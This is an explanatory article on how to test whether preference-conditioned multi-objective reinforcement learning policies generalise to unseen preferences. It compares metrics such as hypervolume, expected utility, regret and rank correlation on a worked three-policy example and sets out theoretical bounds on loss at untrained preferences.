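# Testing whether reinforcement learning policies generalise to unseen preferences: held-out preferences and metrics

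## Preference-conditioned policies and what counts as an unseen preference

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions in its environment bring the most reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the total reward a policy collects is its return. In the standard setting, the reward is a single number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a separate reward for each objective because many tasks have conflicting goals. A walking robot, for example, can rarely both move fast and save energy. The right compromise depends on the user, so a preference-conditioned policy takes the user's priorities as an extra input and should adapt its behaviour to them. Developers want such a policy to serve any priorities a user supplies, including ones that never came up in training. Testing whether it does so is harder than it looks, partly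 because "never came up in training" can mean several things.

### Returns, preferences and the best policy for each

The return vector of a policy with several objectives lists its expected total reward on each one. Two return vectors can't always be ranked, because each may be higher on a different objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir, where storing more water for irrigation raises the risk of a flood. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The return vectors of policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front.

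To pick one policy from the front, the user supplies a preference vector, which has one non-negative weight per objective, with the weights summing to one. The set of all such vectors is the preference simplex, which is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three. Each vertex puts all the weight on one objective. Scaling the weights to sum to one doesn't change which policy is best, because, as Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) point out in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, the best policy stays the same when all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number.

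Linear scalarisation scores each return vector by the weighted sum of its entries. Each weight is the amount that one unit of its objective adds to the score, so if the designer switches an energy objective from kilojoules to joules, the same weights represent a very different preference.

In a small example with two objectives, the three achievable policies are A, which returns (10, 1), B, which returns (7, 7), and C, which returns (1, 10). None of them dominates another. If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, then A scores 10w + (1 − w) = 1 + 9w, B always scores 7, and C scores w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w. As w increases, C's score falls to 7 at w = 1/3, and A's rises to 7 at w = 2/3.

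| Weight w on the first objective | A scores | B scores | C scores | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 10 | C |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 7 | 8.2 | C |
| 1/3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | B and C tie |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 | B |
| 2/3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | A and B tie |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 7 | 2.8 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 1 | A |

So C is best below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 2/3, and A above 2/3. The best return vector is constant within each region and changes abruptly at the borders. Larger problems can have the same structure. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) introduces Minecart, a test environment in which a cart mines two ores and sells them while burning fuel. Its preference simplex splits into seven regions, each with its own best policy. In one region, the weight on fuel is so high that the best policy is to collect nothing.

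Some policies on the front have no region of weights where they score highest. Suppose a fourth policy, D, returns (8, 4). None of A, B and C dominates it, yet its score of 4 + 4w is never the highest. It comes closest at w = 2/3, where it scores 6.67 and the best score is 7. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, list this as a known limit of linear scalarisation, along with its inability to enforce a strict ranking of objectives. They use it anyway, as most of the field does, because it is simple and its weights are easy to interpret. A set that contains a best policy for every linear preference is called a convex coverage set. In the example, A, B and C form one, so D is not needed.

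### Why developers train one policy for all preferences

The oldest alternative is to fix the weights before training. Hayes and colleagues object that this makes an engineer guess at trade-offs that the people affected should decide, and that the agent needs retraining whenever those people change their minds. Another alternative is to train a separate policy for each of many preference vectors, but the number of policies can grow quickly. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) used a task in which the agent walks down a binary tree to a fruit with six nutrients. Every fruit is the best choice for some preference, so a tree of depth 5 needs 32 solutions and one of depth 7 needs 128. The problem is worse for large language models, and He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, call a separate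 training run per preference neither practical nor scalable.

Training a separate policy for each preference also wastes effort. Similar preferences often call for similar behaviour, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues note, and each separate run has to learn the shared part again. A conditioned policy learns it once, because a single network serves every preference. The user can also change the preference while the policy is running. Halfway through a game of Tetris, de las Heras Molins and colleagues switched the preference weights from dropping pieces quickly and clearing combinations to rotating pieces. After a short lag, the agent rotated pieces far more often, with no further training.

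Abels and colleagues introduced their conditioned network for video-game-like tasks. The same idea now appears in language models and robotics, where *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies it to humanoid control.

During training, the algorithm typically draws a new preference vector at the start of each episode and feeds it to the policy along with the state of the environment. The policy acts, and the environment returns a reward for each objective. The algorithm weights those rewards (or estimates derived from them) by the preference vector and adjusts the network to raise the weighted sum.

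Many methods draw preference vectors uniformly from the simplex. Others favour certain regions, such as a cone of directions in which the policy already performs well. He et al. use a fixed list of eleven vectors for their two-objective language models, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and write the weights into the prompt.

The sampling rule alone does not determine what the policy learns from. Abels and colleagues warned that a network may overfit to the region of preferences currently of interest and forget the others, so they updated it on a past preference alongside each current one. Reusing data creates a newer problem. In *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026) relabel stored experience as if the user had asked for the trade-off that the agent happened to achieve.

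In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) tested this sort of relabelling with four algorithms, and their results gave little support to the claim in the earlier paper's title. Performance fell in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and environment and rose in one. They illustrate the cause with a hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. Its movement in that time has little to do with the balance of speed and energy it was asked for, but relabelling treats the balance it achieved as the request. After many such episodes, the network that estimates returns has learned mostly from a narrow cluster of preferences. Mixing three parts of the requested preference vector with one part of the achieved vector restored performance to baseline in 16 of the 19 cases where it had fallen.

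A test preference vector can lie inside the stated training range and still be far from most of the vectors the network was trained on. The safest way to record that range is to log the vectors used in the updates.

### What "unseen" can mean

A held-out preference is a preference vector excluded from training and used in testing. How difficult it is for the policy depends on where the vector lies in preference space.

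In the mildest case, an unseen preference falls between close neighbours in the training set. If a policy is trained at w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then w = 0.37 is unseen but lies between two training values, 0.3 and 0.4. In the three-policy example, B is the best policy at both 0.37 and 0.4. He and colleagues similarly define an unseen preference as any valid vector absent from the training list. They add that every such test is one of interpolation, because their list includes the vertices.

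When the gap between training preferences is wide, interpolating between two good behaviours may not produce a good one. Suppose training covers only weights up to 0.3 and from 0.7 upwards, and the evaluator tests w = 0.5. This is still an interpolation test, because the new vector lies between trained ones. But every training preference favoured either A or C, and the best choice is now B, which was never best in training. A policy that responds to the intermediate weight by choosing A or C with equal probability gets an average return of (5.5, 5.5) and a score of 5.5, whereas B would score 7.

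Testing a preference outside the trained range is a test of extrapolation, because the policy has trained on preferences on only one side of it. For example, if training covers weights from 0.4 to 0.6, B is best throughout, but at w = 0.9 A is best. With more than two objectives, a preference is outside the range if it lies outside the convex hull of the trained vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The hull is a generous criterion for interpolation, because training on just three vertices puts a whole triangle of preferences inside it, including the centre, which is far from all three.

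When a policy learns from logged data rather than from its own trials, the preferences in that data can have gaps or span a short range even if no evaluator held any out. In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observe that such data often comes from users who behave differently and who together do not cover every preference. Their experiments compare complete datasets with "Shattered" ones, which have regions missing from the middle, and "Narrow" ones, which have a restricted range.

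In the last group of cases, a new objective, such as quietness for the walking robot, adds a weight to the preference vector. A policy trained on speed and energy has no input for that weight and was never rewarded in training for being quiet.

A new form of utility keeps the objectives but changes how the user values them. A user who requires at least 8 units of the first objective, and then wants as much of the second as possible, prefers D at (8, 4) to A at (10, 1). No value of w expresses that preference. The same weights can also express a different preference under another formula. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, study a non-linear score called smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. They prove that, under mild conditions, each preference has exactly one best return vector under this score, and that this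 vector changes continuously with the preference, without the jumps seen in the three-policy example.

All this makes the bare word "unseen" a weak claim, and weakest where training draws from the whole continuous simplex. The chance that a random test vector exactly repeats a training vector is then zero, so almost every test is new in the literal sense. None of the test vectors is unlike training, however. After 1,000 uniform draws with two objectives, a random test weight lies on average about 0.0005 from the nearest trained one. (With six objectives the same draws spread much more thinly, but no region is systematically missing.)

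Yang and colleagues say that their agent faces "unseen preferences" after training. Their formulas draw the training preferences from the same distribution over which they average the test error. This is a sound test of whether the policy learned the kind of preferences it was trained on, but it doesn't test generalisation to gaps within the training range or to preferences outside it.

### Three choices in every evaluation

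However an evaluator defines "unseen", the result depends on which preference vectors they test, what they compare the policy's performance with, and which metric they use to summarise it.

The choice of test vectors alone can determine the result. In the three-policy example, a policy that ignores its input and always plays B gets full marks when tested at w = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but fails when 0.1 and 0.9 are added. De las Heras Molins and colleagues use thirty equally spaced vectors, which cover the simplex but test generalisation to regions missing from training only if the training left some out.

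A raw score means little without a reference to compare it with. A score of 7 is the best possible at w = 0.5, but at w = 0.9 it is 2.1 below what A would score. Alegre and colleagues measure this shortfall, called regret, against the best policy for each preference, which must be known or well estimated. Yang and colleagues could compare with the optimum in their two small navigation tasks. For a dialogue system and a Super Mario game, they reported average utility, which can rank methods without showing how far the best one is from the optimum. De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared their conditioned agent with two agents that never receive the preference vector, which tests whether the conditioning has any benefit.

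Some metrics use only the set of return vectors a policy can reach, while others also record which preference produced each return. The difference matters because a policy that plays A whenever it should play C, and C whenever it should play A, reaches the same set of return vectors as a perfect policy. A metric of the first kind would give both policies the same score.

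## What the metrics measure

In the example where policies A, B and C return (10, 1), (7, 7) and (1, 10), three agents choose between the policies in different ways. The correct agent plays the best policy for each preference, which is C when w, the weight on the first objective, is below 1/3, B when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and A when w is above 2/3. The constant agent always plays B. The swapped agent also plays B where B is best, but it plays A where C is best and C where A is best. For every preference, the correct agent does at least as well as the constant agent, which does at least as well as the swapped agent. Several standard metrics nevertheless rank the agents in a different order.

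In the formulas below, p is a preference vector (here p = (w, 1 − w)), v(p) is the return vector the agent achieves when given p, and S is the set of return vectors it achieves across all tested preferences. The product p · v, the weighted sum from linear scalarisation, is the utility of v to a user with preference p.

### Hypervolume

De las Heras Molins and colleagues call hypervolume arguably the most commonly reported metric in the field. The evaluator picks a reference point r that is worse than the returns of interest, draws a box from r to each return vector, and measures the volume that the boxes cover together:

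HV(S; r) = volume of the union of the boxes [r, v], for all v in S

With two objectives, this is an area with a staircase edge. For the correct agent and r = (0, 0), the staircase has height 10 for the first unit, 7 for the next six and 1 for the last three, so the area is 10 + 42 + 3 = 55. The constant agent has a single 7-by-7 box, with area 49. The swapped agent reaches the same three return vectors as the correct one, so it also gets 55 and scores higher than the constant agent.

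The main attraction of hypervolume is that a developer can compute it without knowing who will use the system, how they will weigh the objectives, or whether their utility is linear. If one set completely dominates another, the dominating set always has the larger hypervolume, which many other set metrics do not guarantee. Hayes and colleagues add that a set with the largest possible hypervolume must contain the whole Pareto front, apart from any points at the edges that contribute no volume.

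However, hypervolume depends heavily on r, and the ranking of agents can too. With r = (0, 0), an agent that reaches only A and C has a hypervolume of 19, while the constant agent, which reaches only B, has 49. With r = (−10, −10), their hypervolumes are 319 and 289, so the ranking reverses.

The reference point also determines which policies contribute most to hypervolume. Hayes and colleagues warn that one extra solution at the end of an objective's range can raise hypervolume a lot, even if users have little interest in it. De las Heras Molins and colleagues instead describe a bias towards the central regions. Both effects appear in the example. Removing B from the correct agent's set reduces the area by 36 units with any of the reference points used here. Removing A reduces it by 3 units when r = (0, 0) and by 303 units when r = (−100, −100).

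Switching an objective from kilojoules to joules multiplies every hypervolume by 1,000, but the ranking stays the same if the reference point r is converted too. Normalisation can change the ranking because it can move r relative to the returns. De las Heras Molins and colleagues rescale each objective by the lowest and highest returns across all the algorithms they compare, then place r 0.1 beyond the worst values on the front. Under a scheme like this, adding one very poor algorithm stretches the range and shifts r relative to the other algorithms' returns. Bonin and colleagues sensibly report a hypervolume result only if its sign is the same under all four combinations of two reference points and two normalisation schemes.

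Hypervolume can also increase without any benefit to users with linear preferences. Policy D, which returns (8, 4), is never the best choice for any such user, but adding it raises the correct agent's hypervolume from 55 to 58. Hayes and colleagues conclude that hypervolume is not applicable when utility is linear. This is awkward for the field because most conditioned policies train on linear preferences and most papers about them report hypervolume.

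Poor responses can also have no effect on hypervolume. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023) states that only undominated solutions enter the calculation. If an agent returned (2, 2) for twenty of thirty test preferences and reached A, B and C with the other ten, its hypervolume would still be 55.

### Sparsity

A set can have a large hypervolume and still leave wide gaps between its return vectors, so many papers report sparsity next to it. For each objective, the evaluator sorts the returns, squares the gap between each neighbouring pair and adds up the squares. Dividing the total over all objectives by the number of gaps gives:

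Sp(S) = 1/(|S| − 1) × Σ_d Σ_i (v_d[i] − v_d[i+1])²

Here |S| is the number of return vectors and v_d[i] is the i-th largest return on objective d. Lower sparsity is better, because a dense front gives the user a finer choice of trade-offs. The correct agent has gaps of 3 and 6 on each objective, so its sparsity is (9 + 36 + 9 + 36)/2 = 45.

Used alone, the metric gives better scores to agents that barely respond to the preference. An agent whose only returns are (7, 7) and (6.9, 7.1) has a sparsity of 0.02, which looks far better than 45. The constant agent has only one return vector, so the formula divides zero by zero, and a program that outputs zero in that case gives it a perfect score.

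*Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends looking for low sparsity and high hypervolume together. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) report both metrics for a method that learns its objectives from several teachers' feedback. Reading the metrics together helps expose a collapsed front, but it doesn't distinguish the correct agent from the swapped one, because both metrics use only S.

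Sparsity can also be misleading when the front is good. Multiplying one objective by ten multiplies its contribution to sparsity by a hundred. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also caution against comparing sets of different sizes. For example, adding policy D halves the correct agent's sparsity, from 45 to about 23, without benefiting any linear user.

### Comparisons with a known front

In small test environments, the evaluator may know the true front and can measure how much of it the agent has found. One such measure, the additive ε-indicator, is the smallest ε for which every return vector on the true front is matched by a vector in S that is at most ε lower on each objective. For the constant agent, ε is 3, because B is 3 lower than A on the first objective and 3 lower than C on the second.

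Hayes and colleagues consider this metric more useful than hypervolume because it bounds how much utility a user can lose. Suppose a user's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that sum to one. If some vector in S is within ε of the user's ideal vector on every objective, its utility also falls short by at most ε. The user therefore loses at most ε, provided they get the best vector in S.

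Yang and colleagues used a coverage ratio, borrowed from the evaluation of search engines. Precision is the share of the agent's return vectors that match one in the true coverage set, within a tolerance. Recall is the share of the coverage set that the agent has found. The ratio is their harmonic mean:

CR = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The constant agent has precision 1 and recall 1/3, so its ratio is 0.5. Hayes and colleagues object that the ratio penalises harmless extra policies. Adding D to the correct agent's set lowers its precision to 3/4 and its ratio from 1 to 0.86, though no linear user is worse off. Every missing policy also counts the same, however many users need it, and the choice of tolerance can change which algorithm scores highest.

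### "Expected utility" names two quantities

In 2015, most of these comparisons used metrics that did not directly express what users would gain. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, argued that evaluators should compare algorithms by user utility instead, and proposed two metrics for doing so, one for the expected utility and one for the largest loss. They were writing about algorithms that output a set of solutions. For linear preferences, the first metric is:

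Best-available expected utility = average over p of [ max over v in S of p · v ]

For each preference, the evaluator searches the whole set for the return vector that scores highest under that preference, then averages these best scores across preferences. If w is uniform between 0 and 1, the correct agent's best available score averages 8.5 in each outer third of the range and 7 in the middle third, so it averages 8 overall.

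This gives a very different view of the policies from hypervolume. Without A, the correct agent's expected utility would fall from 8 to 7.5, and without B it would fall only to 7.75. A is thus worth twice as much as B to these users, whereas hypervolume with r = (0, 0) makes B twelve times as valuable as A. Hayes and colleagues saw a similar divergence when they trained controllers for a dam. In one training iteration expected utility almost doubled, while hypervolume rose by 30%. (The percentages are hard to compare directly, since each depends on where its scale has its zero.)

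For a set of separate policies, the formula describes how the system would work in use. Someone measures each policy, and each user then gets the one that scores highest for them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *C-MORL*, call this selection rule the "set max policy" and use it to serve unseen preferences. *BEAVER* (2025), a benchmark for multi-objective agents, uses the same rule to define expected utility. Adikari and colleagues likewise report the best return across the learned set for each teacher.

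A preference-conditioned policy has no such selection step. The user supplies p, and the agent does whatever it has learned to do with that input. What users receive on average is:

Delivered expected utility = average over p of [ p · v(p) ]

In their September 2026 paper, Bonin and colleagues define expected utility as the average of the weighted rewards over preferences. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) use the same average in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* but call it "utility". De las Heras Molins and colleagues, writing in May 2026 about conditioned policies, use the best-available formula. They warn that it assumes a perfectly rational choice and can overestimate the utility the agent will realistically provide.

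The swapped agent shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Its best-available utility is 8, because A, B and C are all in its set, but its delivered utility is 4, because users in the outer thirds get 2.5 on average and those in the middle third get 7.

A paper's formula may not show which version of the metric its code computes. Bonin and colleagues define the delivered version, but they also describe the metric as a function of the front that the agent realised. A front does not record which preference produced each return, so a calculation from the front alone could only give the best-available version. It is therefore safer to check the code before comparing numbers across papers.

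Both delivered utility and best-available utility are worth reporting because together they separate two kinds of loss. If the two use the same preferences and exact expected returns, delivered utility can't exceed best-available utility, because v(p) is a member of S. The gap between them is the utility lost when the agent has a suitable behaviour but doesn't use it for the right input. The gap between best-available utility and the optimum comes from behaviours the agent never learned. The constant agent loses 1, all through missing behaviours, and the swapped agent loses 4, all through wrong responses.

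The constant agent needs more training, but a developer could fix the swapped agent without retraining it. They would measure its returns at many inputs, then pass it w = 0.9 whenever a user asked for 0.1. With that lookup step in place, best-available utility would correctly describe the system.

Measurement noise complicates the comparison. Evaluators estimate return vectors from a limited number of episodes, and the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If an evaluator runs the constant agent at thirty preferences, the thirty estimates scatter around (7, 7), and the best-available figure tends to exceed 7 although every user gets 7 on average. Hayes and colleagues point out that such errors can hide the best policy and misstate the value of the one chosen. They recommend a separate, thorough evaluation of every policy before anyone selects from the set.

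Both utility metrics are useful because they use the units users care about, but the evaluator has to specify which preferences the users have. Hayes and colleagues stress that the average needs a good prior over utility functions, and a uniform distribution over weights is only one possible assumption. If half the users care only about the first objective and half only about the second, the correct, constant and swapped agents deliver utilities of 10, 7 and 1. If all the users have weights close to 0.5, each agent delivers 7.

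### Regret, worst cases and pairwise wins

An average can also conceal a group of users whom the agent serves badly. Calculating regret separately at each preference brings such a group to light:

Regret(p) = [ max over all policies of p · v ] − p · v(p)

The constant agent has no regret in the middle third of the range, but its regret rises to 3 at each vertex, where the swapped agent's regret reaches 9. Plotting regret against w shows which users lose and how much, and the highest point of the plot is the worst-case regret. Worst-case regret matters more than the average to a developer who has promised to serve any preference.

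Maximum utility loss, the second metric from Zintgraf and colleagues, sounds like the same thing. In the form that Hayes and colleagues give, it is:

MUL = max over p of [ max over v in S* of p · v − max over v in S of p · v ]

S* is the truly optimal set. The second term again takes the best vector in S, so maximum utility loss has the same ambiguity as expected utility. The swapped agent has a maximum utility loss of 0 but a worst-case regret of 9.

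When the optimal set is unknown, Hayes and colleagues suggest using the union of the solutions found by all the compared algorithms instead. This is practical, but if every algorithm misses the same good policy, the measured losses will be too small.

Chen and colleagues rescale utility separately for each preference, so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert trained by a single-objective algorithm scores 100. This stops preferences with large returns from dominating the average. The expert is itself a trained policy, so a score of 100 may not be the optimum.

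Measured worst-case regret depends on the choice of test vectors, because it is only the highest regret among the vectors tested. An evaluator who tested the constant agent from w = 0.1 to w = 0.9 would report a worst-case regret of 2.1, although the regret at the vertices is 3. For an agent that ignores its input, testing the vertices is enough, because its regret is a convex function of p and so is highest at a vertex. A conditioned agent can fail anywhere in the simplex, including between two preferences that it handles well.

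Another way to look past the average is to count wins. Chen and colleagues use episodic dominance, the share of preferences at which one algorithm does at least as well as another:

ED(X, Y) = share of p for which p · g_X ≥ p · g_Y

Here g_X and g_Y are the total return vectors from an episode played by each algorithm. The test uses 500 uniformly sampled preference vectors and is repeated with five random seeds. The metric shows whether an algorithm wins across most of the simplex or has a higher average because of a few preferences.

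The metric counts wins without measuring their size. Against the correct agent, the constant and swapped agents both score 1/3 because each ties in the middle and loses elsewhere, although the constant agent loses by at most 3 and the swapped agent by up to 9. Ties also count as wins for whichever algorithm is listed first, so the correct agent scores 1 against the constant agent, and their scores in the two directions add up to 4/3. Chen and colleagues list the rival first when they compare it with their own method, so any ties count for the rival.

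### Agreement between preference and behaviour

Utility metrics measure the outcome for the user, but an operator may also want to know whether the preference input controls the agent's behaviour. For example, raising the weight on energy saving should make a robot save more energy. Agreement metrics compare the input weights with the resulting returns, mainly to detect an agent that ignores or inverts its input.

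Cosine similarity treats the preference vector and the return vector as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(p, v) = p · v / (|p| × |v|)

|p| and |v| are the lengths of the two arrows. A value of 1 means that the returns are exactly proportional to the weights, and because the formula divides by length, the size of the returns has no effect. At w = 0.5, an agent that returned (1, 1) would score 1, the same as B with (7, 7).

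De las Heras Molins and colleagues also criticise the metric for hiding the sign of the error. At w = 0.5, an agent that plays A and favours the first objective too much scores 0.77, as does an agent that plays C and favours the second too much.

Cosine similarity also rewards returns proportional to the preference vector, which is not what a linear user wants. At w = 2/3 the preference vector is (2/3, 1/3). D's return of (8, 4) points in that direction, so D gets a perfect cosine of 1, while A and B score 0.93 and 0.95. Yet either A or B would serve that user better than D.

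De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose rank correlation instead. The evaluator tests n preferences, ranks them by their weight on objective d, ranks them again by the return on objective d, and checks how well the two rankings agree. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the ranks:

ρ_d = cov(R(W_d), R(V_d)) / (σ(R(W_d)) × σ(R(V_d)))

W_d and V_d are the lists of weights and returns for objective d, R converts a list to ranks, cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the return always rises with its weight, and −1 that it always falls. Kendall's coefficient compares the tests two at a time. In its basic form it is:

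τ_d = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend Kendall if the only expectation is that returns rise with the weights, and Spearman if they should also rise roughly in proportion, because Spearman accounts for the size of rank differences. But Spearman still uses only ranks, so it can't show whether moving up one rank raised the return by 0.01 or by 10.

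On the running example with many evenly spaced tests, the correct agent's Spearman coefficient is about 0.94 for each objective. It is below 1 because the agent uses the same policy throughout each third of the range, so many of its returns tie. Kendall's basic coefficient is about 0.67 for the same agent, and a common version that adjusts for ties gives 0.82. The swapped agent's Spearman coefficient is −0.94, and the negative sign shows the inversion.

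The coefficient is undefined for the constant agent, because its returns don't vary and the formula divides by zero. In a real experiment, noise would make the returns vary slightly, and the coefficient would take an arbitrary value, usually near zero. De las Heras Molins and colleagues regard the coefficient as uninformative for agents that never receive the preference, and point instead to the low variance of those agents' returns.

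A high correlation between preference weights and returns is not evidence that an agent performs well. For example, an agent that returns (w, 1 − w) never earns more than 1 on either objective. Its returns rise with the weights, so its Spearman coefficient is 1, which is higher than the correct agent's. But its delivered utility is 0.67, compared with 8 for the correct agent.

With three or more objectives, even a perfect agent can have a low coefficient. Suppose a walking robot has separate weights for speed, distance covered and energy saving. With weights of (0.3, 0.7, 0) it should run, because speed also increases distance. With (0.4, 0, 0.6) it may do better to slow down and save energy, so its speed falls even though the weight on speed has risen. A low or negative coefficient therefore needs investigation before anyone concludes that the agent is at fault. De las Heras Molins and colleagues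 list reward design, training problems and the structure of the environment as possible causes. They report the coefficient for each objective separately, because a total over all objectives can hide one that doesn't respond to its weight.

### The three agents compared

The table gives every score for w uniform between 0 and 1, with the reference point at (0, 0). Spearman's coefficient is the same for both objectives.

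| Metric | Correct agent | Constant agent | Swapped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 55 | 49 | 55 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 45 | undefined | 45 |
| Best-available expected utility | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Maximum utility loss | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Delivered expected utility | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Worst-case regret | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Episodic dominance over the correct agent | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
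| Spearman's coefficient | 0.94 | undefined | −0.94 |

The first four metrics use only the set of return vectors, and the swapped agent scores the same as the correct one on all four. The other five use what each agent did at each preference, and all five give the two agents different scores. An agent that ignores its input still scores 0.88 on mean cosine similarity, one of these five, so a high value needs to be compared with a baseline.

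These differences appear only because the tests span the whole simplex. If every test preference lies between 1/3 and 2/3, all three agents play B every time, so every metric gives the same result for all three. Each has a hypervolume of 49, delivers 7 and shows no regret, and Spearman's coefficient is undefined.

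## What theory guarantees at preferences that were never trained

An evaluator can run an agent on only finitely many preferences, so tests alone cannot confirm a developer's claim that the agent serves every preference. If utility is linear, the evaluator can also use geometry to bound how much utility a policy trained at one preference can lose at another, and to find the preferences where a test is most likely to expose a missing behaviour.

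### The best achievable utility is convex

Let U(p) be the highest utility that any policy can achieve at preference p:

U(p) = max over all policies of p · v

A policy with a fixed return vector v has a utility that is linear in w. In the running example, U is the highest of the three policies' lines at each w, so it falls from 10 to 7, stays at 7 between w = 1/3 and w = 2/3, and rises back to 10. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes this upper surface as piecewise linear and convex.

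A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points. To see why U is convex, take a preference m that lies between p and q, so that m = λp + (1 − λ)q for some λ between 0 and 1. If v is the best return vector at m, then:

U(m) = λ(p · v) + (1 − λ)(q · v) ≤ λU(p) + (1 − λ)U(q)

The inequality holds because v can't score more than U(p) at p or more than U(q) at q.

The straight pieces also require that only finitely many policies matter. An environment with finitely many states and actions meets this condition because it has finitely many deterministic policies and, for any fixed weights, one of them is optimal. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) proves both properties for the optimal value in every state.

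Convexity lets an evaluator bound the optimum at a preference that was never trained. Suppose optimal policies are available at w = 0.3, where U is 7.3, and at w = 0.4, where U is 7. At w = 0.37, the optimum is at most 7.09, the value on the straight line between those two points. It is at least 7, because B, the optimal policy at w = 0.4, still scores 7 there. The evaluator therefore knows the optimum to within 0.09.

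### What a trained policy loses at another preference

Suppose v_q is the return vector of a policy that is optimal at a trained preference q, and v_p is the best return vector at a new preference p. Using the trained policy at p loses p · (v_p − v_q). Because v_q is the best choice at q, the product q · (v_p − v_q) is zero or negative, and subtracting it can't make the total smaller. So:

loss ≤ (p − q) · (v_p − v_q) ≤ Σ_d |p_d − q_d| × |v_p,d − v_q,d|

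The loss is at most the change in each weight times the difference in return on that objective, added up over the objectives.

The evaluator doesn't know v_p, since finding it would mean training at p. But they can replace each return difference with the largest one possible on that objective, which is 9 for both objectives in the running example. If each weight differs by 0.05 from its value in the nearest trained preference, the bound is 0.05 × 9 + 0.05 × 9 = 0.9. If each differs by 0.3, the bound is 5.4.

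The true losses are smaller than the bound. The worst case at a distance of 0.05 is 0.45, which occurs when the trained preference sits at a border between two regions. At a distance of 0.3, the worst case is 2.7. The bound is twice as large in both cases because it allows for a direct jump from A to C, and in this example B lies between them. Without B, the bound would be exact. A and C tie at w = 0.5, and at w = 0.45 A scores 5.05 against C's 5.95, a loss of 0.9, which equals the bound.

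A bound of 5.4 is close to useless here, because even the constant agent, which always plays B, never loses more than 3. The bound also shows that whether a preference counts as "near" depends on the units of the returns. A weight change of 0.05 is small for an objective whose return varies by 9 but very large for one whose return varies by 9,000.

If the trained policy falls short of the optimum at q by e, the same argument holds with e added to the bound.

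### The nearest trained preference as a baseline

Suppose a developer trains eleven policies, at w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and serves each user the policy from the nearest trained preference. This lookup table switches from C to B at w = 0.35 instead of the ideal 1/3, and from B to A at 0.65 instead of 2/3. Its largest loss is 0.15. Its average loss over all preferences is 0.0025, so it averages 7.9975 compared with an optimum of 8.

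The table would pass almost any interpolation test inside that grid, although it only copies a neighbour between trained preferences. A conditioned network's score of 7.99 on the same test is therefore not evidence that it can do anything the table can't. The baseline to beat is "use the nearest trained preference", which takes little compute to run on a conditioned network. The evaluator feeds the network the nearest trained preference instead of the requested one, then scores the return with the requested weights.

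A network can improve on the baseline table only where training was sparse. If the developer skips training at w = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the table plays A or C throughout the middle third. Its loss reaches 1.5 at w = 0.5, and its average utility drops to 7.75. A network that plays B in the gap would average 8.

A stronger table scores every stored policy with the user's weights and picks the best. With all eleven policies, it would be optimal everywhere because it contains A, B and C. With the gap, it would get 7.75, the same as the simpler table, because neither contains B.

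A conditioned network doesn't inherit the table's guarantee. If v(p) is what the network returns when given p, its regret splits into two parts:

regret(p) = [ U(p) − p · v(q) ] + [ p · v(q) − p · v(p) ]

The first part is what the network would lose by treating p as q. The transfer bound limits this loss if the network is near-optimal at q. The second part is what the network loses by responding differently to p. It is zero for the nearest-preference table, but can be large for a network unless behaviour changes smoothly between the two inputs. If each objective's return differs by at most k between q and p, the second part is at most k.

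A policy that changes smoothly with the preference can perform badly, because the best return vector jumps at the borders between regions. Suppose the best policy for one preference steers a robot left around an obstacle, and the best policy for another steers it right. A network that blends the two for preferences in between drives the robot into the obstacle. Kubo and colleagues note that earlier single-network methods typically assumed a regular relation between preference and policy without verifying it. They bound how fast the best return vector can change with the preference under smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, in environments with finitely many states and actions. The bound holds only among preferences whose weights all stay above some positive minimum, which excludes the vertices. They also show that their exact algorithm keeps the policy continuous in the preference after any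 finite number of updates if the initial policy is continuous, but they offer no such analysis for the neural network version.

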